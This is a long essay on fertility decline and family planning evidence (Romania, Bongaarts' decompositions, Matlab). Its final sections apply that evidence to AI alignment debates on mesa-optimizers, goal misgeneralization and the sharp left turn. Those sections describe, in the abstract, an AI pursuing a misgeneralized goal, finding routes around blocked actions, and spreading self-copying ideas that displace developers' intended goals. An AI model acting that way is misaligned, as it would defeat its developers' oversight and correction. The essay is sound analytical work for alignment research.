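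Easier access to contraception seems to have permanently reduced births among poorer women. The federal government funded more than 650 local family planning programmes between 1964 and 1973. Birth rates in the counties that received them were about 2 percent lower within five years and remained almost as low after fifteen. If women had only postponed having children, most of that difference should have disappeared by then. Assuming only poor women used the programmes, births among users fell by 20 to 30 percent within a decade.

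A recent trial found that price still affects some American women's choice of contraception. Bailey, Brito Rebolledo and colleagues gave vouchers for free or heavily discounted contraception to women already seeking care at subsidized clinics, and many chose different methods as a result (*Does Increasing Financial Access to Contraception in the U.S. Reduce Unintended Pregnancies?*, 2025). Citlalli Chávez-Nava, writing for the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that unintended pregnancies fell by 16 percent and abortions by 12 percent after two years. Births also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. Some of the prevented pregnancies would have ended in abortion, so preventing them did not reduce births.

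### Romania's abortion ban

In the mid-1960s, abortion was legal in Romania and was the usual way couples limited family size. In October 1966 the government suddenly banned it for most women, and modern contraceptives were hard to find. The total fertility rate jumped from 1.9 in 1966 to 3.7 in 1967. It then fell even though the ban remained in force, to below 3 by 1970 and close to 2 in the early 1980s.

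The yearly birth rate almost doubled, but family size did not grow nearly as much. Many women who gave birth in 1967 had a child sooner than they intended and then had fewer in later years. Couples also fell back on withdrawal and illegal abortion.

Pop-Eleches (2010), in *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education, and Fertility*, estimated that women who spent most of their reproductive years under the ban had, on average, about half a child more over their lifetimes than they otherwise would have. That is a large change to impose on millions of families, but it is little more than a quarter of the jump in the yearly rate.

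The effect in Romania is also close in size to the long-run effect of the Matlab programme, but in the opposite direction. The total fertility rate in Matlab fell by about four births per woman between 1966 and 2010. Neither case compares birth control with no birth control at all, because Romanians found substitutes and women in the comparison half of Matlab could get some contraceptives. Both suggest that a large change in access, by itself, changes completed family size by a fraction of a child, while the demographic transition has usually reduced it by several children.

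### When programmes change what people want

The argument over access assumes that family planning programmes prevent unwanted births and leave wishes alone. Bongaarts tested that assumption with 104 surveys from 25 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. He gave each country's public programme a score from 0 to 100 according to how well it met the demand for contraception, and followed changes within each country over time. His simplest model was

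births = 6.63 − 0.127 × years of women's schooling − 0.026 × programme score

South Africa and Zimbabwe had the highest scores, at 62, so by the model's estimate their programmes prevented 62 × 0.026, or 1.6, births per woman. Bongaarts then ran the same regression on wanted and unwanted births separately. Each point on the score was associated with 0.021 fewer wanted births and 0.005 fewer unwanted ones. By this estimate, 81 percent of the programmes' effect came from a fall in wanted fertility.

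He suggests that the programmes persuaded people to want fewer children. Many programmes supply contraceptives and also promote small families on the radio, at public meetings and through counsellors. He also thinks the small effect on unwanted births is misleading, because women who want fewer children spend more years at risk of an unwanted birth, and without the programmes such births would have risen.

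Bongaarts did not test how the programmes worked, so the idea that they worked by persuasion is a guess. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Women who already want fewer children have more reason to visit a public clinic, and a government may expand its clinics when it sees demand growing. Either would raise a programme's score even if the programme persuaded no one.

The way demographers count wanted births creates another difficulty, because contraception can lower the count without changing how many children people want. Suppose Marie, the farmer's wife from the earlier examples, wants six children. If she has her first at 22 and another every three years, she has her sixth at 37. If she uses contraception to wait five years between births, she has her fifth and last at 42. All five count as wanted because she wanted six. Wanted fertility has fallen by one birth, although Marie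 still wants the same number of children.

Some of the 81 percent could therefore come from women who used contraception to put off births, as many African women do. These women would be avoiding births without aiming for a particular number of children. Their use would be an effect of the supply of contraception, although it would appear in the statistics as a fall in the demand for children. The regression cannot separate these women from others who heard a broadcast and decided that three children were enough.

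Direct evidence on persuasion is mixed. Brazilian soap operas reduced births without supplying contraceptives, but the debates and films in Burkina Faso changed neither beliefs nor births, and in Matlab the ideal number of children fell by the same amount with or without the visits. Vogl concludes that the supply of modern contraceptives has not reshaped fertility on its own, and that programmes have helped couples carry out their wishes and sometimes change them.

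A single visit from a health worker can make contraception easier to get and also lead a woman to want fewer children. The worker might tell a mother that injections are safe, show her where to get them and mention that three children are easier to educate than six. If the mother starts using injections, researchers can't tell from her later births whether easier access or a wish for fewer children affected how many she had.

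## Whether a share can be assigned to planning

Demographers have tried to divide the fall in births between changes in how many children people wanted and better control over how many they had. Their estimates of the share due to better control range from under 20 percent to over 90 percent. Some of that spread reflects real differences between countries, but much of it arises because researchers make different assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. None of the estimates measures explicit planning, which can be involved both in deciding how many children to have and in avoiding having more.

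### Births between two limits

John Bongaarts devised the usual method in 1993 by adapting a framework from the economist Richard Easterlin. He placed fertility between two limits, the number of births women want and the number they would have without contraception. Otieno, Otieno and colleagues (2020), in *Trends in fertility preference implementation among selected Eastern African countries*, give his formula as

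fertility = I × wanted fertility + (1 − I) × natural fertility

Here I is preference implementation, or how fully couples avoid births they do not want. If I is 1, women have only the births they want, and if it is 0, they have as many as they would without contraception. Natural fertility is a little narrower here than in Henry's definition, because it also excludes couples who use contraception only to space their births.

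Surveys measure actual and wanted births, but nobody can observe natural fertility in a population that uses contraception. Researchers estimate it from U, the share of married women who use a method:

natural fertility = actual fertility / (1 − 1.02 × U)

In Kenya in 2014, women had an average of 3.9 births and wanted 3.1. About 58 percent of married women used contraception, which implies a natural fertility of 9.6 births. Without contraception, women would have had 6.5 more births than they wanted. They avoided 5.7 of these, so the share of unwanted births avoided (I) was just under 0.9.

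### One decline and several shares

The following population is invented to show how the formula behaves. Natural fertility stays at eight births per woman. At first women want six children and I is 0.3, and later they want two and I is 0.95.

fertility at the start = 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4

fertility at the end = 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.3

Fertility has fallen by 5.1 births per woman. A change in wishes alone would have lowered it by 1.2, and a change in control alone by 1.3. The other 2.6 births, about half the total, required both changes. Women who want two children but can hardly avoid a pregnancy have large families, and so do women with excellent control who want six.

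The share of the fall assigned to control therefore depends on when control improves. If it improves while women still want six children, it removes 1.3 births, or about 25 percent of the fall. If it improves after they have come to want two, the same improvement removes 3.9 births, or about 76 percent, because women who want fewer children have more births to avoid.

Two other comparisons are also reasonable, and each gives a different share:

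| Question about the invented population | Births credited to control | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| How many more births did couples prevent at the end than at the start, for whatever reason? | 5.1 | 100% |
| If women had come to want two children but control had not improved, how many more births would they have had? | 3.9 | 76% |
| If control had improved but women still wanted six, how far would births have fallen? | 1.3 | 25% |
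| How far did unwanted births fall? | 1.1 | 22% |

All four answers are correct. Someone who asks what share of the decline control "caused" has not yet said which of them is wanted.

### What averaging can settle

Game theorists have a similar problem when players earn something together that none could earn alone. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the players one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each adds on joining. This average is now called the Shapley value. With wishes and control there are only two orders. Control adds 1.3 births in one and 3.9 in the other, so its share is the average, 2.6 births, or 51 percent. The share for wishes is 2.5 births, or 49 percent.

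The formula that Otieno and colleagues take from Bongaarts for dividing up a decline gives the same result. It multiplies the change in each factor by the average level of the others:

fall in births = fall in wanted × average I + rise in I × (average natural − average wanted) + fall in natural × (1 − average I)

For the invented population, this is 4 × 0.625 + 0.65 × (8 − 4) + 0, or 2.5 + 2.6.

Averaging guarantees that the shares add up to 100 percent and favours neither factor. It also matches a possible history in which wishes and control changed in step throughout. If control improved mostly after wishes had fallen, the average understates control's share.

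Frequent surveys reduce this problem because researchers can divide up the change over each short interval and add the results. Between 2003 and 2014, wanted fertility in Kenya fell by 0.5 births and I rose by 0.16. The part of the fall in fertility that depended on both changes was 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.08 births, out of a total of one birth. But comparable surveys of what women want began only in the 1970s, so nobody can do this calculation for Sweden or France.

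The average also depends on how many causes the researcher lists. Yeatman and Sennott (2024), in *Fertility Desires and Contraceptive Transition*, distinguish between whether people find contraception acceptable and whether they can get it. Suppose control in the invented population improves only if both change. The 2.6 births that needed changes in both wishes and control now need three changes, and each gets a third of the credit. The two parts of control then account for 3.0 births, so control's share rises from 51 to 59 percent although the population has not changed.

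### Estimates for real declines

Bongaarts divided up the fertility declines in 12 developing countries during the 1980s and attributed an average of 66 percent of the fall to better implementation of reproductive preferences. Later studies using his formula produced very different results. Tripathy, Sarangi and Mohanty applied it to Indian states in *Reproductive Preference Implementation Index and Fertility Changes in India* (2008), and Otieno and colleagues applied it to four East African countries.

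| Decline | Fall in births per woman | Due to wishes | Due to control | Due to natural fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian states, average, 1992–98 | 0.39 | 67% | 20% | 14% |
| Kenya, 2003–14 | 1.00 | 45% | 84% | −29% |
| Rwanda, 2005–14 | 1.89 | 37% | 97% | −34% |
| Tanzania, 2004–15 | 0.49 | 42% | 94% | −36% |
| Uganda, 2000–11 | 0.68 | 46% | 50% | 4% |

The negative figures mean that estimated natural fertility rose, which by itself would have increased births. Results also varied widely between Indian states. In Tamil Nadu, control accounted for 79 percent of a small decline and wishes for 6 percent. In Uttar Pradesh, wishes accounted for 60 percent of a larger decline, and control got slightly worse.

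A simpler method subtracts wanted births from all births to get unwanted births, then compares how far wanted and unwanted births have each fallen. *The Effects of Family Planning Programs on Wanted and Unwanted Fertility* (Bongaarts, 2021) did this for 54 developing countries and found that the fall in unwanted births made up 40 percent of the total decline. The share was 14 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 65 percent elsewhere. Most African countries are at an earlier stage of the decline, when birth control has to improve just to keep unwanted births from rising.

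Subtraction therefore tends to attribute little of the fall in births to control. In the invented population, the number of births that couples prevent rises from 0.6 to 5.7 per woman, but unwanted births fall by only 1.1. The method attributes the rest of the fall to wishes, as if couples who wanted fewer children automatically had the means to have fewer.

Casterline (2009), in *Demographic Transition and Unwanted Fertility*, showed how much the result depends on such choices. Using simple subtraction, he found that the median share attributed to unwanted births across 44 countries was 26 percent. He then calculated the rate of unwanted births among women who wanted no more children, rather than among all women. If the number of such women doubles and the number of unwanted births stays the same, the usual rate does not change, but these women's average risk halves. With this correction,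 the median share rose to 40 percent.

Casterline's method also roughly estimates how much of the decline came from women who were not trying to stop having children. In his most detailed version, a median of 35 percent came from lower birth rates among women who still wanted another child, and 15 percent from later or less frequent marriage. Some of the women who wanted another child were deliberately delaying it, which could be avoidance without a target, but the data do not show how many. Much of the effect of changes in marriage was probably unintended limitation, though Casterline notes that researchers disagree about whether people marry later partly because they want fewer children.

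Estimates of the share due to wishes are lowest in studies of contraceptive use. *Fertility Preferences and Contraceptive Change in Low‐ and Middle‐Income Countries* (Ibitoye, Casterline and Zhang, 2022) examined the rise of modern contraception among married women in 59 countries. Changes in what women wanted explained less than 10 percent of the rise, or about 15 percent when the researchers allowed for how many children women already had. Nearly all the rest came from greater use among women with the same wishes.

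That result partly reflects how surveys measure wishes. Ibitoye and colleagues used questions about whether a woman wants another child and how soon, not how many she wants in total. Suppose women marry at 18, want six children and have one every three years from the age of 21. They have the last at 36, so they want no more for nine of their 27 married years before they turn 45, or 33 percent. A generation later, women marry at 26, want three children and have them at 28, 33 and 38. They want no more for seven of their 19 married years before 45, or 37 percent. Desired family size has halved, but the share of wives who want no more children has risen by only four percentage points.

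Bongaarts, in *Fertility transitions in the Global South*, makes this objection and adds that wishes and control are not independent. Women who want fewer children have more births to avoid, so they have more reason to use contraception carefully. If falling wishes cause control to improve, a method that treats the two as separate underestimates the effect of wishes. Control can also affect wishes, since people who find that they can control births may start to want fewer.

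Bongaarts considers the long-run comparisons of wanted and unwanted births the least flawed. In these comparisons, a fall in wanted births accounts for between 53 and 74 percent of the decline in birth rates in developing countries. He thinks this may be slightly too high, because any control over births that people's wishes might have encouraged is counted as an effect of those wishes. The range is a reasonable estimate of the role of wanted births since the 1970s, but it does not measure how much of the decline was planned.

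### Successful control and planning

Preference implementation measures how closely births match wishes, and a couple can have the number of children they want without planning, or plan and still miss it. Suppose Marie and Jean, the farming couple, decide on three children, rely on withdrawal and have five. Their score is low, although they planned. If their daughter also wants three and has a reliable contraceptive, her score will be higher even if she plans no more carefully than they did.

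A high score doesn't require a target either. Kate Fisher's interviewees, who avoided pregnancies with only a vague upper limit in mind, would score well on this index. So would a couple who put off the next birth each year until they were too old to have one, as long as they ended up with about the number they said they wanted.

Some scores have little to do with intention. The index should lie between 0 and 1, but Otieno and colleagues calculated 1.23 for Mtwara, a region of Tanzania, because women there had fewer births than they said they wanted. They attribute the region's low fertility to long periods of infertility after each birth, not to heavy use of contraception. The index also cannot be calculated for couples who want eight children where natural fertility is eight, even if they have thought hard about why they want eight, because the formula divides zero by zero.

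Survey figures on "planned" births are no better a measure. Bongaarts and Hodgson (2022), in *Fertility Transition in the Developing World*, compared developing countries by how many children women want. In countries where women want seven or more, they average 7.6 pregnancies, 19 percent of them unplanned. In countries where women want fewer than three, they average 3.8 pregnancies, 59 percent of them unplanned. The average woman in the second group has about one abortion and one unwanted or mistimed birth. Pregnancies are least likely to be planned in the countries with the smallest families, where women may have to avoid conceiving for twenty years or more.

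In these figures, a birth counts as planned if the woman wanted a child at that time. A mother who never considered preventing her seventh birth may be counted as having planned it. A woman who ends an unplanned pregnancy may have decided against the birth only after conceiving.

### Planning means and planning ends

Couples can plan how many children to want as well as how to avoid births. Suppose that school fees double. Marie and Jean compare life with three children and life with six, decide on three, and use withdrawal to avoid having more. They have planned both the number and the method. Their neighbours also want three children, but only because everyone in the village now does, so they have planned only the method.

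Surveys record the same answers from both couples. The formula counts the choice of three children as wanted fertility and the success in stopping as control. Crediting planning only with control would leave out the comparison that led Marie and Jean to have a small family. In the invented population, planning's averaged share would be 51 percent if all of the control and none of the wishes were planned. It would be 100 percent if the wishes were planned too, and below 51 percent if some of the control came from habit or from restraint that couples practised for other reasons.

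To measure the planning of ends, researchers would need to know how many children people would have wanted if they had followed custom instead of weighing the alternatives. The surveys behind these estimates record what women want but cannot show what the same women would otherwise have wanted. Responses to pensions and inheritance law suggest that some couples weighed distant consequences, while the effect of Brazilian soap operas suggests that others got their wishes from people they saw on television.

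Researchers can at least study which attitudes go with smaller desired families. *Falling Fertility* reports that the average ideal number of children in high-income countries fell from 2.42 to 2.31 between 2012 and 2022, and estimates how much of the fall went with each change in attitudes. One of the most important changes was a growing belief that children interfere with their parents' freedom. This finding gives a closer description of people's reasons, but a person could reach that belief by comparing possible futures or simply absorb it from friends.

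Whether something is a means or an end also depends on which decision is being considered. Stopping at three children is an end when Marie and Jean choose a contraceptive, but a means when they think about how to pay for school. Schooling may itself be a means to status, which they may never have chosen to want. A couple can therefore plan their family size carefully in pursuit of a goal they did not plan.

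### Plans made by other people

Governments also plan births, and the effect of their programmes is easier to define as the difference between actual births and the births that would have occurred without the programme, if couples could still use other methods. Miller and Babiarz reviewed studies of this kind in *Family Planning Program Effects* (2016) and found that programmes explained 4 to 20 percent of fertility decline. That range covers only the studies that found a significant effect, so the typical programme may have had a smaller one.

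The estimate for Malaysia, which introduced family planning district by district in the 1960s and 1970s, is near the middle of the range. *Family Planning and Fertility Behavior* (2017) estimates that the programme lowered the total fertility rate by about a quarter of a birth per woman, or 10 percent of the national decline. The programme reduced the chance of another birth by a quarter among women who already had several children, but it reduced the overall chance of a birth in a given year by only 5 percent. Women also married about half a year later.

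Bongaarts has long put the effect higher. *The Causes of Stalling Fertility Transitions* (Bongaarts 2005) estimates that a strong programme lowers fertility by about one birth per woman. His 2021 analysis of sub-Saharan Africa puts the effect of the most successful programmes at about 1.5 births. It also uses a different measure of wanted fertility, which lowers his estimate of the share of the programmes' effect that came through changes in wanted births from 81 to 64 percent. If programmes did change how many children couples wanted, governments planned part of what the formula attributes to couples' wishes.

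Government programmes can account for a small share of the fall in births even if couples' own planning accounts for a large share. The Romanian government banned abortion to raise the number of births, but most couples found other ways to limit their families. Inventors can also have a large role when couples plan for themselves, since a woman who takes the pill is using the result of a search that chemists carried out for her.

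These shares overlap, so adding them does not give a meaningful total. Suppose a woman in Matlab avoided a birth by taking pills that a health worker brought to her door. If the birth would have happened without her decision, without the health worker or without the chemists who developed the pill, then each was fully responsible for preventing it, and their shares add up to 300 percent. In practice, the shares of the health worker and the chemists are smaller because there were substitutes for what they provided. Without the health worker, the woman might have bought pills or persuaded her husband to use withdrawal, but either would still have required someone in the marriage to try to avoid a birth.

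## What the demographic evidence means for arguments about learned optimizers

Nobody can put a figure on how much of the decline in birth rates was planned, so anyone who cites the decline in an argument about AI has to say whether the argument depends on that figure. The argument that a learned system's own search can defeat the process that produced it does, because birth rates are an example of this only to the extent that couples searched for ways to have fewer children. Other arguments require only that people became far more capable and did not use their new abilities to leave more descendants.

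*Risks from Learned Optimization* reserves the term mesa-optimizer for a product of training that itself searches through possible plans. An argument that keeps to this strict definition has two advantages over a looser one. It identifies a specific danger, which is that such a system can find another plan when one fails. It also suggests a remedy, because researchers might be able to find an explicit objective inside the system and check it.

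### Whether people fit the definition

Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) objects that humans, supposedly the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, clearly do not meet the definition, because most of their optimizing is implicit. In the comments, Barnett argued that a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, after heuristics have done most of the work to narrow the options. He saw little reason to think the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective. He asked why, if humans don't qualify, we should expect mesa-optimizers to be the main real-world examples of this kind of failure.

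Much of what couples did fits his description. Kate Fisher's interviewees kept their families small with a vague upper limit in mind and hardly discussed it. Young women in Malawi changed their ideal number of children within six years, which would be surprising if that number were a fixed objective.

Surveys of desired family size also illustrate one of Barnett's practical worries, that researchers will look for an explicit objective in systems that have none. When demographers ask women how many children they want, some give no number, and some of those who do may have thought of it only because the interviewer asked.

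But birth rates also show the limits of his objection. A couple practising withdrawal interrupt sex they both want because of what might happen nine months later. Couples who had fewer children because the farm would one day be divided were probably looking decades ahead. Choosing whether to have a baby next year is a search over only two options, but a couple who make that choice every year can end up with a very small family.

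### A little planning

One commenter replied to Barnett with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol has no plans to escape but would walk out if she found a door open. Bob is like Carol for most of the day, but he spends about an hour working on a way out.

Bob's life looks much like Carol's, but for the prison's architect he is almost as great a risk as Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90 percent reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail at once. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Bob, however, can look for a way to make them all fail together. The commenter concluded that explicit planning for the wrong goal matters if it explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour, even if it explains none of the rest.

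Contraception shows how much a little planning can do. In David and Sanderson's model, a couple using only withdrawal, with a few moments of care each month, can prevent six of the ten births they would otherwise have, even if they do everything else out of habit.

Romania's abortion ban of 1966 blocked the usual way of limiting births, like an extra layer of security. If Romanian couples had been like Carol, births should have risen and stayed high. Instead, births jumped and then fell most of the way back as couples turned to withdrawal and illegal abortion. Couples did little searching, since people already knew these methods, but it was enough to defeat most of the ban's purpose.

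The comparison with prisoners leaves out where the goal came from. Bob already wants to escape when the story begins. In the demographic transition, people's goals changed too, and a couple's skill at avoiding births doesn't explain why they came to want two children when their grandparents had wanted six or had no number in mind.

### Capabilities that outrun goals

Another reply to Barnett was that the argument for risk does not depend on the definition. It requires only that "the AI system's capabilities might generalize without its objective generalizing". A system has an objective in this sense if treating it as though it had one is a good way to predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance.

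One commenter in the discussion distinguished three levels of worry, from the most general to the most specific. The first is that a trained system behaves badly in new conditions in some arbitrary way. The second is that it makes sense to say the system pursues a goal, and the goal differs from the one it was trained for. The third is that the system contains an explicit search, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function. The commenter wanted people to worry about the second. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* largely agreed, and was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers.

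The middle version requires the least from the demographic evidence and gets the most support from it. The people of Uppsala whom Goodman and colleagues studied had more wealth and better medicine than any of their ancestors, but far fewer children than would have maximized their fitness. Whether or not anyone planned it, they failed to turn capability into fitness, although the same capability has also kept many more people alive.

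An observer who takes the intentional stance can easily infer a goal that isn't there. Becker showed that households choosing at random respond to a tighter budget much as careful planners would. An observer could credit these households with a goal they don't have, and would make bad predictions when something other than the budget changed. The fall in births is compatible with people pursuing status, well-schooled children, freedom or a comfortable home. Demographers can therefore be confident that people are not maximizing fitness and still be unsure what they are pursuing instead. Someone studying an AI system could be in the same position, and would need to know the system's actual goal to predict what it will do next.

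### What selection favoured

A more modest argument, common among alignment writers, is that people trade fitness against other things they value. Few would let a surgeon remove their enjoyment of music, for example, in return for an extra grandchild. Birth records mostly help date this behaviour. In eighteenth-century western Europe, many women married late or not at all. Some of that waiting may have helped families keep enough land for their heirs, but the pattern looks more like people pursuing several aims than people devoted to leaving descendants. People probably were not fitness maximizers even before births fell, and the fall was a change in how many children they had while pursuing their various aims.

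Some writers add a much stronger claim, that the future would not be good if AI systems valued goodness only in the way people value fitness. Birth rates can't settle this, because there is no way to work out from Sweden's net reproduction rate, which is well below replacement, how much goodness such a future would lack. That would depend on what else the AI systems valued.

Others question whether fitness was ever a target. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight holds that selection optimized only reproduction, but points to Kaj Sotala for a somewhat contrary view. On that view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. When soot blackened the trees around English cities, dark peppered moths survived better than pale ones, and when the air cleared the advantage reversed. If dark moths leave four surviving offspring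 and pale ones three, those numbers are their fitness. They measure how well each colour is doing at the time, and a year later pale moths may have the higher number.

On this view, evolution gave people many separate desires, including a desire for children, and a new environment changes how much weight each one gets. Contraception is then a poor example of a broken link between sex and genetic fitness, because leaving descendants always required adults who wanted to keep babies alive, as well as sex.

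The demographic evidence supports the claim that concern for children has survived the spread of contraception. Free contraception hardly changed the number of births in rural Burkina Faso, where most of the women wanted another child. In South Korea, parents invest heavily in each child's education and have fewer children as a result.

The further idea that an evolved rule still adjusts the weights as it did in the past has less support. One suggestion is that wealth returns people to the outlook of foragers, who tend to prefer smaller families than farmers do. The !Kung foragers fit this suggestion poorly, because the women wanted more children than they had.

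Denying that fitness was a target also weakens the alignment argument less than it might seem to. Whether or not evolution had a target, people with much the same inherited desires had more surviving children in one environment than in another.

### Intelligence as the culprit

dynomight divides the supposed failure of evolution into two parts: how well it broke reproduction down into simpler subgoals, and how well it got people to pursue them. The essay takes seven subgoals from psychology and scores how strongly modern people pursue each, from 0 for complete disregard to 10 for as strongly as in the evolutionary past.

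| Subgoal | Score |
|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 |
| Safety | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The average is 8.2. The numbers are openly made up, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. dynomight concludes that the subgoals held up well but their connection to fitness did not, in significant part because people can think and plan. A planner can work out how to get a drive's reward without the result that used to come with it.

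The essay's most striking example is a Dutch sperm donor who may have a thousand biological children. Hardly any men try to match him, because donating sperm satisfies none of the seven subgoals. This is good evidence that inherited drives can completely fail to motivate people to take a new opportunity to reproduce. But his number of children is a poor benchmark for a whole population. Where there are as many men as women, the average man can't have more children than the average woman, however many sperm banks there are.

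The timing of the decline is also hard to explain by intelligence. People in 1750 could presumably reason as well as their great-grandchildren, and withdrawal was already an ancient method. Yet the twin records suggest that few couples in France or Québec were aiming for a particular number of children. Intelligence stayed much the same while Swedish births fell by two-thirds. Planning made the fall possible, but something else must have triggered it, such as a change in what neighbours and priests would tolerate or in what a child cost. The part of the decline due to later or less frequent marriage may have needed no planning of births at all.

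dynomight also thinks that culture deserves much of the credit for the reproduction that still occurs. The Amish, with their large families, fit this well. But the newspapers that reported the trial of 1877 and the soap operas of Brazil pushed births the other way. Culture can hold births up or bring them down, so birth rates would not necessarily be lower without it.

### Planners and misfiring drives

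People who cite contraception often combine two different lessons: a planner with the wrong goal will look for another route if somebody blocks its current one, and drives that worked in one environment can misfire in the next without any search.

Barnett gives an example of the second in a machine. An agent in a maze earns rewards by opening chests, and each chest takes a key. If keys are scarce during training, heading for the nearest key is a good way to score. The agent needs only to follow the wall until it sees a key, then move towards it. In a maze with three chests and thirty keys, it would keep collecting keys long after it had enough. The agent never compares plans, though an observer might mistake it for a planner that values keys. Vlad Mikulik, who also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, liked the proposed demonstration but was unsure whether collecting keys with such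 a simple policy would count as mesa-optimization.

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, 2021), an early experimental study of such failures, demonstrated agents that kept their abilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursued the wrong objective. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization. Such an agent poses different risks from one that stops working, because it uses its skills to pursue the wrong objective. But this behavior is not enough to show that the agent chooses its actions by search, just as three baptisms in a parish register are not enough to show that a couple planned the size of their family.

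A better way to tell the two apart is to change the conditions and see what the system does. Governments, researchers and chance have done this to human couples:

| Change | If couples plan births | If drives for sex and status misfire | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual method becomes illegal | Couples find another and births fall back | Births rise and stay high | Romania: births nearly doubled, then fell back |
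| Contraception becomes free | Births fall only if couples want fewer | Births fall, because no drive opposes it | Burkina Faso: almost no change |
| A couple has twins | Fewer later births, if they have a target | No change in later births | England, 1900–49: probably fewer, with wide margins of error |

In the places studied, the results favour planning over a simple misfire as an explanation of how couples controlled births. They are much weaker evidence about why couples wanted the families they did. In South Korea, an old concern with status may have made each child more expensive under a new kind of school system, and parents then chose to have fewer. If so, the goal came from a misfiring drive, and parents achieved it by planning. An AI system could similarly acquire a goal through a quirk of its training and then search competently for ways to achieve it. Training it in more varied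 conditions might prevent the quirk, but once the system can search, blocking bad actions one at a time may work no better than Romania's ban did.

### Differences between evolution and AI training

Pope (2023) rejects the analogy altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. In the discussion of *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope clarified that he objects both to treating humanity's sudden rise as evidence for such a jump and to using evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development. Birth rates are relevant only to the second objection.

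One difference is that people pass on what they learn through culture. Selection adjusts genes once a generation, while a brain learns throughout life. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second over a twenty-year generation, or about 1.2 billion in total. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. This estimate is very crude, because it treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. But the direction is clearly right for births, because birth rates have recently fallen too fast for genetic change to explain.

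Pope infers that ancestral and modern humans are different training runs. In the usual argument, a system finishes training and then encounters a new environment. But a woman born in Seoul in 1990 grew up there, and her brain learned from that environment rather than from the savannah. This account fits the slower changes in family size well.

Pope's argument fits the sudden changes less well, because in those cases people who had already grown up changed their behaviour when conditions changed. English births began to fall in 1877 among people who had grown up before the Bradlaugh-Besant trial, and the Romanians who got round the abortion ban were already adults when it began. Pope could answer that people never stop learning, so their training was still going on. The closest parallel would then be an AI system that continues to learn while in use.

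He also calls the misalignment between human values and fitness "near-total", which is too strong a description of the birth data, since worldwide fertility is still close to replacement.

The other large difference is supervision. As Pope points out, evolution does not intervene when an animal is learning something that will reduce its fitness. AI developers can watch a system as it learns and correct it. *A lens on the sharp left turn* describes Steven Byrnes's way of keeping part of the analogy, which is to replace evolution with a designer called Ev, who sets up humanity's initial conditions and is then absent for 100,000 years. How well the evidence from birth rates applies to AI then depends on how closely developers resemble Ev.

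Having an overseer who can intervene is not always enough. The Romanian government intervened forcefully to raise the birth rate, but it could change only what couples were allowed to do. Developers can restrict what a system does and can also change the parameters that produce its goals, provided they notice the problem and know what to change.

That control could weaken if AI systems begin to learn from one another. dynomight fears that ideas encouraging systems to copy themselves would then spread, whatever goals the developers had chosen. But in models of the demographic transition, a preference for small families can spread by imitation even though the people who hold it have fewer children. Ideas that spread among AI systems might likewise not increase the number of systems, and they could still displace the goals developers intended.
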